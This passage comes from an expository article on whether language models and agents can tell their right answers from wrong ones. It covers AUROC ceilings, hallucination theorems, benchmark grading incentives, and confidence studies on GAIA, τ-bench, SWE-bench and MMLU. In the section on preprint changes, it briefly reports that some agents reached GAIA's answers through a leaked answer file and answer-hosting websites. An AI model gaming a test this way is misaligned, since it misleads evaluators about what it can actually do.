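| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 33% | 8% |

The published scores are rounded, so the last two columns could be off by a few points. For three of the models, one extra answer exposed about two thirds of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined about a third of the questions before the check, which probably removed many of its borderline questions.

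Some of the errors left after the check aren't confident ones. A wrong answer that a model gives 70% of the time will come up twice in a row about half the time. More samples would therefore expose some of the remaining errors, but not those the model makes nearly every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies these "self-consistent errors", in which a model repeats the same wrong response across many random samples. It tested four representative kinds of error detection, including some that don't rely on agreement between samples, and all four had clear trouble detecting such errors.

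### How high AUROC can go

Even a model with no confident errors may have an AUROC below 1, because some of its close calls will turn out right. Suppose a model's confidence is calibrated, and let $p$ be the chance that an output is correct, given all the information behind that confidence. Draw two outputs at random, with chances $p$ and $p'$. The first is right and the second wrong with probability $p(1-p')$, and the reverse happens with probability $p'(1-p)$. If $p$ is larger than $p'$, confidence ranks the pair correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second. The difference between the two probabilities is

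$$p(1-p') - p'(1-p) = p - p'.$$

Averaged over all draws, the probability of a correctly ranked pair therefore exceeds that of a wrongly ranked pair by $E|p-p'|$, the average gap between two random outputs. With accuracy $a$, the probability of drawing one right and one wrong output is $2a(1-a)$. AUROC considers only these mixed pairs and counts ties as half, so it is ½ plus half the excess among them:

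$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E|p-p'|}{4a(1-a)}.$$

For Model B, two random answers have different confidences with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. When they differ, the gap is 0.5, so the average gap is 0.16. Dividing this by 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 gives 0.444, and adding ½ gives an AUROC of 0.944, the same as pair counting. Model A's average gap is zero, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The formula also matches figures from medicine. *Risk prediction for individual patients* gives an AUROC of 0.83 when patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0.72 when they are spread evenly from 50% to 100%. The formula gives 0.833 and 0.722. *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models* describes a closely related quantity, the Gini index, as the "separation" between individuals' predicted probabilities.

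No confidence score that uses the same information can exceed this AUROC, because ranking an output with a lower $p$ above one with a higher $p$ would produce more wrongly ranked pairs on average. Rewording the request for a confidence figure, or recalibrating the figure afterwards, can at best recover the ranking by $p$, and improving on that ranking requires new information about the outputs.

The highest possible AUROC can be low even for a model whose confidence in each answer equals its chance of being right. If those chances are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, accuracy is 90%, the average gap between two questions' chances is 0.067, and the AUROC is 0.685. Reaching an AUROC of 0.9 at the same accuracy would take an average gap of 0.144, and some sets of questions don't vary enough in difficulty for that.

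The tendency to give the favoured answer lowers the ceiling a little further. On a yes/no question, an answer should never have less than a 50% chance of being right, because the model could switch to the other one. With $k$ options, the best option has a chance of at least $1/k$. The average gap is then widest when every output has a chance of either $1/k$ or 1, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - 1/k}{2a\,(1 - 1/k)}.$$

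| Accuracy | Highest AUROC, yes/no questions | Highest AUROC, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 75% | 0.833 | 0.944 |
| 90% | 0.944 | 0.981 |
| 98% | 0.990 | 0.997 |

Model B is exactly at the limit for yes/no questions because it makes errors only when it guesses at random. The limit is restrictive for a model that is barely better than chance but loose for an accurate one, and it almost disappears when there are many possible answers. It can't explain the much lower AUROCs that Yona and colleagues report for realistic factual questions. That shortfall must have other causes, such as confident errors, questions of similar difficulty, or confidence scores that leave out some of the model's information.

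### How AUROC can fall as accuracy rises

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, 82 with high confidence and 8 with low. Of its 10 wrong answers, 2 have high confidence and 8 have low. Among the 900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has higher confidence in 82 × 8 = 656, and 228 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (656 + 114)/900 = 0.856.

Now let a better model turn some of the 16 low-confidence answers into right answers with high confidence, drawing equally on those that were right and those that were wrong:

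| Low-confidence answers improved | Accuracy | AUROC | Answers flagged for review | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.856 | 16 | 2 of 84 |
| 8 | 94% | 0.812 | 8 | 2 of 92 |
| 12 | 96% | 0.740 | 4 | 2 of 96 |
| 16 | 98% | 0.5 | 0 | 2 of 100 |

By the last row, the model's confidence no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. Its users are still better off than before, because they have no answers to review and the same two errors get through as when they had to check 16. The error rate among unflagged answers has also dropped slightly, from 2.4% to 2%. AUROC fell because the improved model no longer makes the errors that were easy to flag.

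If the better model had instead corrected the two confident errors and changed nothing else, accuracy would have risen to 92% and AUROC to 0.957. So how progress affects AUROC depends on which errors disappear first. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that self-consistent errors stay about as frequent, or become more frequent, as models get larger, which suggests that close calls often disappear first. If total errors fall meanwhile, confident errors make up a growing share of those that remain.

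The same thing happens when a model checks its work before answering. The model can fix the mistakes it finds, so the final output contains only those it missed. Its AUROC may look poor because it has already corrected the errors it could recognise. A flat or falling AUROC across model generations is therefore weak evidence that models are getting worse at recognising mistakes, unless the number of confident errors is also rising.

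### Judging text in general and judging one's own answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem connecting the errors a model generates to errors in judging whether a text is valid. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. The theorem is mainly about base models, which have been pretrained on a large body of text but have not gone through the later stages of training.

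Start with a set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training data follow a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The model is a distribution $\hat p$ that tries to match it, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to $\mathcal{E}$. (These are probabilities of producing a text, unlike the chances of being correct in the AUROC formula.)

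The theorem compares err with the result of a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items come from $p$ and are valid, and the other half are drawn evenly from all the errors. The model serves as the judge, in that a text counts as valid if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. With $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ as the share of items this rule misjudges, the theorem states that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

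The second term is the number of valid texts per error, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts that the rule accepts. It measures how much the model's total probability for those texts differs from their share of the training data.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately:

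- Every error that the rule accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Accepted errors therefore count at least twice as much in err as in $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.
- Among rejected texts, the valid ones are the misjudged items. Their share of the test is half their probability under $p$. The model gives the whole rejected region about the same probability as $p$ does, to within $\delta$. But valid texts can take up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must fall on errors.

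A birthday that never appears in the training data shows how tight the bound can be. There is one valid date and 364 errors, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. It classifies all the errors correctly but misclassifies the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is ½. Since the rule accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.7%.

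Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down together would improve the model's fit to its training data, so an optimiser should already have made that change.

The theorem limits accuracy, however, and it has no bearing on whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Two examples show how far apart these can be, using the version of the theorem that covers questions and answers:

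- A model gets questions about two people equally often. It has memorised one person's birthday and has no information about the other's. The theorem puts its error rate at 49.7% or more. But it gives the memorised date a probability of 1 and each guess a probability of 1/365, so the AUROC is 0.999. It could decline every question about the second person and almost never be wrong.
- Another model gives one date for each of ten people with full confidence, and nine of the dates are right. It passes Is-It-Valid with about 95% of items correct, because it rejects nearly every randomly chosen wrong date. Yet all its own answers have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

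The second model does well on the test but badly on its own outputs because the test draws on all plausible errors, most of which the model would never produce. A user sees only the errors that appear in the model's outputs, which are much harder for the same model to detect.

An earlier result has a title that invites a similar misreading. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. They show that, with at least 99% probability over training sets,

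$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}.$$

The share of facts seen exactly once matters because it is a good estimate of how often new text will contain facts the training data lacked. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This lower bound assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that the training data give no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another. It doesn't apply to facts that appear many times, or to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

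Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in that title to mean that statements a model generates with a given probability turn up about that often in natural text, not that its confidence matches its success rate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything would not be calibrated in this sense, nor would a model that never errs on such facts, but either could still give accurate confidence figures. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of that work, also concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain, even though accuracy will never reach 100%.

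### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Models guess even when they could abstain because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still score it below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

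Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, so the incentive can shape the models. The consistency check on SimpleQA removed between a third and two thirds of errors but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, which would make a model look worse on a leaderboard.

Two smaller OpenAI models show the same thing. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave both of them the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning how they would grade the answers and then with the instruction that only right answers earn credit:

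| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, grading not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, grading not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. Accuracy also doesn't measure how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. The third row shows that it had good reason to decline them. When it had to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got only about 6 of those right, a success rate of 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it had originally chosen to answer. Assuming that the new instruction didn't change its other answers, treating its decision to answer or decline as a two-level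 confidence score gives an AUROC of about 0.73.

This is good evidence that some models have more information about their likely errors than they normally show, but weaker evidence that grading explains the whole problem. Rewarding guesses affects when a model answers, but a model that always answers could still have high confidence in its right answers and low confidence in its wrong ones.

If grading were the only obstacle, stating a penalty for errors should be enough to remove it. Kalai and colleagues tried this with the four larger models. If an error costs $L$ points, a right answer earns one and an abstention earns nothing, then answering pays only when

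$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The threshold is 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

The scores below zero show that telling current models how errors are penalised is not enough to make them appropriately cautious. The incentive explanation could still be right, because a sentence in a prompt may not undo behaviour learned from training on accuracy. Experiments that reward accurate confidence during training test this more directly.

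### When checking is easier than producing

The 2025 paper describes generating valid text as "in some sense harder" than judging whether a text is valid. Models can still find it harder to recognise their own mistakes than to avoid them, though not on every task. Rejecting a random wrong date, for example, is much easier than rejecting a wrong date that the model has just chosen as the best answer.

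Factoring large numbers is an exception. Finding the factors can be very hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Suppose a model proposes factors for 100 numbers, gets 10 right, and checks each answer by multiplying. Its accuracy is 10%, but it can identify all 90 errors, so its AUROC is 1. *The augmentation-automation boundary is discrimination not accuracy* points to software with a test suite and exact arithmetic as tasks where an outside check can identify errors, regardless of how reliable the model's confidence is.

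In many tasks that lie between factoring and recalling a birthday, some errors are easy to check and others aren't. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture by Kalai, adds two answers from an older Claude model, "Pacific Gas and Electric Company" and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". All five are wrong. Comparing the initials is enough to rule out the investment fund and the electricity company. The other three match the letters, so rejecting them requires knowing what the abbreviation means.

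A model can also recognise a likely mistake without being able to check the answer. The 2025 paper includes the example of a request to decrypt a message. With a secure cipher and no key, no feasible computation can find the original text, or even tell it apart from a plausible alternative. But the request is easy to recognise as one the model can't fulfil. So is a question about a stranger's birthday. In both cases, a model can learn from a few hundred graded outputs that answers to such questions are nearly always wrong, and that is all it needs to assign low confidence.

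## Do newer AI agents know better when they have failed a task?

Newer agents fail less often than older ones, but it is much less clear that their confidence has become a better guide to which tasks they failed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton asked agents for their confidence after each task. Discrimination generally improved on one of their two benchmarks but not on the other, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked for confidence before and during each task. Newer and larger models generally discriminated no better in their tests, although Claude models seemed to be improving. The newest model in either study, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026.

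### Asking for confidence after the task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest of which, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from March 2024. They ran each one as an agent on two benchmarks:

- **GAIA** has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short answer, which the agent must match exactly. People typically get more than 90% right.
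- **τ-bench** simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The team used 26 of the original 50 tasks because the other 24 had faults.

The protocol called for five runs of each task, with randomness in word choice turned off where the provider allowed it. At the end of each run, the agent received its whole transcript and a request to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The request included a short checklist of things to consider, such as whether the agent had run into errors and how clear the task had been. If the reply contained no readable number, the software estimated confidence from the count of errors during the run.

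The team chose stated confidence because people who use commercial models through standard interfaces usually have nothing better. They can't see the model's internal activations, and training a separate predictor requires labelled data. Another signal from the same models might be better at identifying failures.

The scores below are from the Princeton dashboard, for three agents that span the period. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench figures from its *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages. The calibration score is 1 minus the expected calibration error, so 1 is best.

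| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: calibration score | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GAIA: AUROC | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: calibration score | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench: AUROC | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

### Better calibration, partly for free

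Calibration improved a great deal on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training have become better at reducing overconfidence. They may well be right, but calibration can also improve without any change in how a model states its confidence.

If an agent is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The team found severe overconfidence in all agents on τ-bench, so adding calibration error to accuracy gives a rough estimate of their average confidence: 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. Average confidence barely changed while accuracy rose from 21% to 80%. For these three models, calibration on τ-bench improved because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high.

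The GAIA results show more real restraint in the models' confidence. By the same calculation, Claude 3 Haiku's average confidence was about 75% and GPT-5.2's was at most 52%, though GPT-5.2 was right far more often. The team also found that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

### No clear gain in discrimination on GAIA

The full GAIA table lists 15 agents. The three most accurate got 73%, 76% and 79% of answers right. Their AUROCs were 0.63, 0.72 and 0.57, an average of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the other twelve. Across all 15 agents, accuracy correlates at 0.77 with the calibration score but at −0.32 with AUROC. With so few agents, the negative correlation could easily be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that more accurate agents discriminate better.

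The most accurate agent has an accuracy of 0.79 and a calibration score of 0.79, the same calibration score it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC of 0.57 is also close to the 0.5 that constant confidence would give.

A less accurate agent can be the safer choice if it is better at discriminating between its right and wrong answers. Suppose an operator accepts only the half of an agent's answers with the highest confidence, and that confidence scores follow normal curves, as in the earlier coverage calculations. The most accurate agent would be wrong on about 18% of the accepted answers. Another agent in the table, with an accuracy of 68.5% but an AUROC of 0.80, would be wrong on about 13%.

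As in those calculations, a large gain in accuracy can outweigh a small loss of discrimination. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, AUROC on GAIA fell from 0.80 to 0.76 while accuracy nearly doubled. Under the same assumption, the error rate in the most confident half of answers falls from about 47% to 20%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not do significantly better on GAIA either by the team's overall predictability score. Calibration and discrimination were also modestly worse on GAIA's harder levels, though results varied a lot between models.

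### A low starting point on τ-bench

On τ-bench, the AUROCs in the table rise from 0.41 to 0.57 to 0.72. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page, from an earlier version of the dashboard, lists 0.42 for that model, released in October 2024, which is worse than chance, as is the 0.41 for Haiku in the table.

The improvement started from a very low base. Rabanser and colleagues also plotted how accuracy changes as an agent drops its least confident results. On τ-bench, this looked no better than dropping results at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their failures. On GAIA, most models had at least some of this ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 stood out. Confidence was therefore less informative to begin with on τ-bench, the benchmark with the better trend.

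The team attributes the diverging trends to differences between the benchmarks. τ-bench has a small set of possible actions and a simulated customer whose replies may indicate whether the request went through, while GAIA agents work on the open web, where failures are harder to anticipate. This explanation sounds plausible, but nobody has tested it, for instance by removing the customer's feedback.

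### What changed after the preprint

The earlier preprint and commentary on it described discrimination as stagnating. That version covered 14 models and 18 months of releases, according to an essay by Rabanser and colleagues. In the final paper, which covers 15 models and 24 months, discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Princeton's *Key Findings* page still has the heading "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates" above a paragraph about diverging trends.

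Princeton lists three main changes between the versions:

- The team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.
- They corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. The old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five runs.
- They closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers. One input file contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers.

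The consistency correction does not affect discrimination, and none of the listed changes alters how the team calculates AUROC. The new conclusion must therefore come mainly from the different set of models and the repaired version of GAIA.

The repairs could have moved AUROC in either direction. An agent that has found the official answer online has good reason to be confident, so leaks can make confidence look more informative than it is when agents solve tasks themselves. The team also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. An agent can easily notice that it couldn't open a file, so this fix removed some easily recognised failures. For both reasons, GAIA figures from before and after the repairs are not directly comparable.

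### Right answers marked wrong

The 24 excluded τ-bench tasks had problems such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. The AUROCs of 13 agents on all 50 tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original version. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, with the largest gains in calibration.

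The dashboard's earlier version has results for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on both the full and the verified task sets. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for all 50 tasks gives an accuracy of 51.6% and an AUROC of 0.623. On the 26 verified tasks, Princeton reports an accuracy of 67.7% and an AUROC of 0.747. The two accuracies imply that the agent succeeded in only about 34% of its runs on the 24 faulty tasks.

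Grading errors lower AUROC because a correct result with high confidence gets recorded as a confident error. Let $A$ be the AUROC with correct grading, and suppose that a share $f$ of the recorded failures are really successes. Their confidence should look like that of any other success, so in a comparison with a recorded success they come out lower only half the time. The measured AUROC is then

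$$(1-f)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}f.$$

With $A = 0.747$ and $f = 0.5$, this gives 0.62, close to the figure for all 50 tasks. Grading errors could account for the whole gap if about 60 of the agent's 79 failed runs on the faulty tasks were really successes. That is a large share, and ambiguous instructions may have contributed to the gap in other ways. A few bad answer keys can change a measured AUROC more than several generations of model development.

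### How little four failures can show

Removing bad tasks made τ-bench cleaner but also smaller. Consider a hypothetical agent that does 26 tasks once, succeeding on 22 and failing on 4, with an AUROC of 0.70. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error with $m$ successes and $n$ failures:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random successes both have higher confidence than one random failure, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random success has higher confidence than two random failures. A common approximation is $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, or 0.538 and 0.576 in this case. The standard error comes out at

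$$\sqrt{\frac{0.210 + 21 \times 0.0485 + 3 \times 0.0865}{88}} = 0.13,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.95. The agent's confidence might be slightly worse than useless or close to perfect. (With so few failures the formula is itself rough, but other versions give intervals that are about as wide or wider.) Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 640 tasks at the same success rate, including around a hundred failures.

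GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench show how little evidence there can be when an agent rarely fails. Its published scores fit three runs of each task rather than five, because an accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs would give that figure. Its outcome consistency of 0.829 implies that five tasks had mixed results, so the agent must have failed two or three others every time. All 16 of its failures therefore came from seven or eight tasks, and its AUROC of 0.72 depends on how confident it was about those few.

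This also limits what one can conclude from the rise in AUROC from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. If each task is counted once, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16, slightly more than the difference. Even if all 78 runs of each model were independent, the standard error would be 0.09, and the rise would still be less than the usual threshold of two standard errors. The evidence for the overall trend on τ-bench is somewhat stronger because it comes from more models. But they all did the same 26 tasks, so a couple of unusual tasks could affect every model's result.

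GAIA's 165 tasks allow more precise comparisons. The AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.80 for the two GAIA agents compared above differ by more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop from 0.80 to 0.76 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is less than one standard error. The evidence that some accurate agents discriminate poorly on GAIA is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that newer agents discriminate better on τ-bench.

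### Why new tasks are worth more than repeated runs

Running the same 26 tasks again seems like an easy way to get more data, but an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, with similar confidence. The second failure adds little. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task, then $K$ runs of $T$ tasks contain about as much information as single runs of

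$$\frac{TK}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

different tasks. When $\rho$ is 0, every repeat is as good as a new task, and when it is 1, repeats are worthless. (The formula is for estimating accuracy, but the same logic applies to AUROC.)

For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, five mixed tasks and 21 consistent ones give a $\rho$ of about 0.6. Three runs of the 26 tasks therefore provide about as much information as 35 different tasks, and five runs as much as 38. No number of repeats would get beyond 43. The Princeton team used repeated runs because they are the only way to find out whether an agent behaves consistently, but they can't show how well its confidence would work on requests outside those 26.

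### Asking before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues used far more tasks. In their first experiment, they gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving each problem before attempting it, then wrote the code in a separate session. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the whole problem before giving its estimate.

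Every model overestimated its success rate. Most distinguished successes from failures better than chance, but within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better at this than weaker ones. Among Claude models, AUROC rose and overconfidence steadily shrank. That trend covers only a handful of models, though, and it started low, as most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. With over a thousand tasks, sampling error is small, around 0.02 for a typical AUROC.

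Estimating success before starting a task is a different test from the Princeton one. An advance estimate can draw only on how hard the problem looks for the model. A later estimate can also draw on the record of the attempt, including error messages and steps that didn't work. Operators need the advance estimate if they want to route tasks to a person before any damage occurs, but they can use both estimates to check finished work.

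### Earning more without choosing better

The second experiment tested whether models learn from experience. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each for one coding problem. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned \$1 if the code worked and cost \$1 if it didn't. The model could see the earlier contracts and their results, and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

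The researchers built the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that none had. With two types of problem and nine places there are $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences, and they used every one. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they swapped some problems so that the same held.) Half of all contracts were therefore winnable, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average. If a model accepts a share $w$ of the winnable contracts and a share $u$ of the unwinnable ones, its average profit per contract is

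$$\frac{w - u}{2},$$

or 50 cents for a model with perfect judgement.

Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. Their AUROC rose only slightly, and the main change was that they accepted fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its AUROC had not improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before, and its profit stayed near zero.

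Profit can rise without better discrimination, because a model that ranks contracts fairly well can still earn little if it accepts almost all of them. A model with an AUROC of 0.75 and the same normal curves as before earns about 4 cents per contract when it accepts 95% of contracts. With the same ranking and a stricter threshold that accepts only the more promising half, it earns 18 cents.

An operator could get much of this gain by setting a stricter threshold on the model's stated confidence, even if the model learned nothing. The experiment is good evidence that some models become more cautious after failing, but much weaker evidence that they get better at recognising which tasks they will fail.

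The models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were sensible given their own estimates. Barkan and colleagues found that, at each level of accumulated profit, a confidence threshold accounted for most decisions, with the model accepting contracts above it and declining those below. The models were also risk-averse, in that they required better than even odds to take an even bet. This helps explain why a small drop in stated confidence could sharply reduce the number of accepted contracts. These results also suggest that models' stated confidence is connected to what they do.

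The contracts left out the 676 problems that some models solved and others didn't, which probably made discrimination easier than it would be in practice. To do well, a model only had to recognise problems that were easy or hard for all the models tested, not its own particular weaknesses. Even so, every model predicted a success rate above 50% after seeing about half of its attempts fail.

### Confidence during long tasks

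The third experiment comes closest to ordinary agent work. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, tried to fix real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, one of which was excluded because of a technical problem. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a piece of code. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its fix.

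For most models, the estimates didn't get better as the agents became familiar with the task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models that solved more tasks typically had no better discrimination.

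In all the Claude Sonnet models, by contrast, AUROC rose over the first steps and then fell below where it had started. Early on, their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. But their confidence also kept rising on the tasks they would fail, until the gap had mostly closed. An agent that has edited several files and seen nothing break has some reason to think it is closer to a solution, but it would have the same reason if it were fixing the wrong thing.

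The researchers had also expected reasoning models to do better, since training them to reason might have taught them to notice when they were making mistakes. But the reasoning models were comparable to the others or worse in both overconfidence and discrimination. In a direct comparison, GPT-5.1's AUROC rose as it worked when reasoning was off, but not when reasoning was set to medium. The AUROC of every other OpenAI model tested rose.

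None of these coding tasks has a human baseline, because paying programmers to attempt them all would cost too much. Barkan and colleagues point to earlier work on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. A human programmer halfway through a difficult bug fix may not give much better estimates than an AI agent.

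How well the models discriminated also depended a good deal on when they were asked. Several Sonnet models recovered much of their lost discrimination when asked to reflect on a fix they had submitted. The Princeton team asked only at that point, which may make Claude models look better than they would if their confidence were monitored during the task. An operator who wants to stop a failing agent before it changes anything important needs good discrimination in the middle of the task, when the Sonnet models were at their worst.

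## Do newer language models know better which of their answers are wrong?

On exam-style questions, the newest models in several families discriminate better than their predecessors, a clearer gain than in the agent studies. The main evidence is Cacioli's *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, now in a corrected second version. In March and April 2026, Cacioli gave 33 models 1,500 four-option questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering subjects from law to physics. Each model picked an option, then stated its confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. The prompt didn't ask for reasoning.

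AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, one of Google's smallest models, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. More accurate models tended to be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Based on the published error counts, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.81 across the 33 models and 0.70 among the 28 with at least 80% accuracy. On GAIA, the web-research benchmark the Princeton team used, the correlation was negative.

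The figures for successive models in the same line are:

| Line | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 94.3%, 94.7%, 95.1%, 94.7% | 0.708, 0.798, 0.806, 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6 | 93.6%, 94.6%, 93.5% | 0.773, 0.795, 0.777 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 86.6%, 90.7%, 95.1% | 0.623, 0.728, 0.731 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3.1 | 93.7%, 94.9% | 0.712, 0.765 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 78.6%, 93.9% | 0.565, 0.771 |
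| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 87.2%, 90.2% | 0.716, 0.734 |

The rise from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. After that the Opus line is flat. Accuracy was flat too, since the last three models made 79, 74 and 80 errors, although Cacioli describes it as still rising.

OpenAI's models don't fit the pattern. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, has an AUROC of 0.649, while GPT-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from August 2025, has 0.793. The two are almost equally accurate (89.5% and 88.1%), and the gap in AUROC is more than five standard errors. GPT-5.4 may have answered without reasoning first here, which GPT-oss-20B never does. GPT-5.4 made 41 errors on formal reasoning questions, compared with 16 for GPT-oss-20B.

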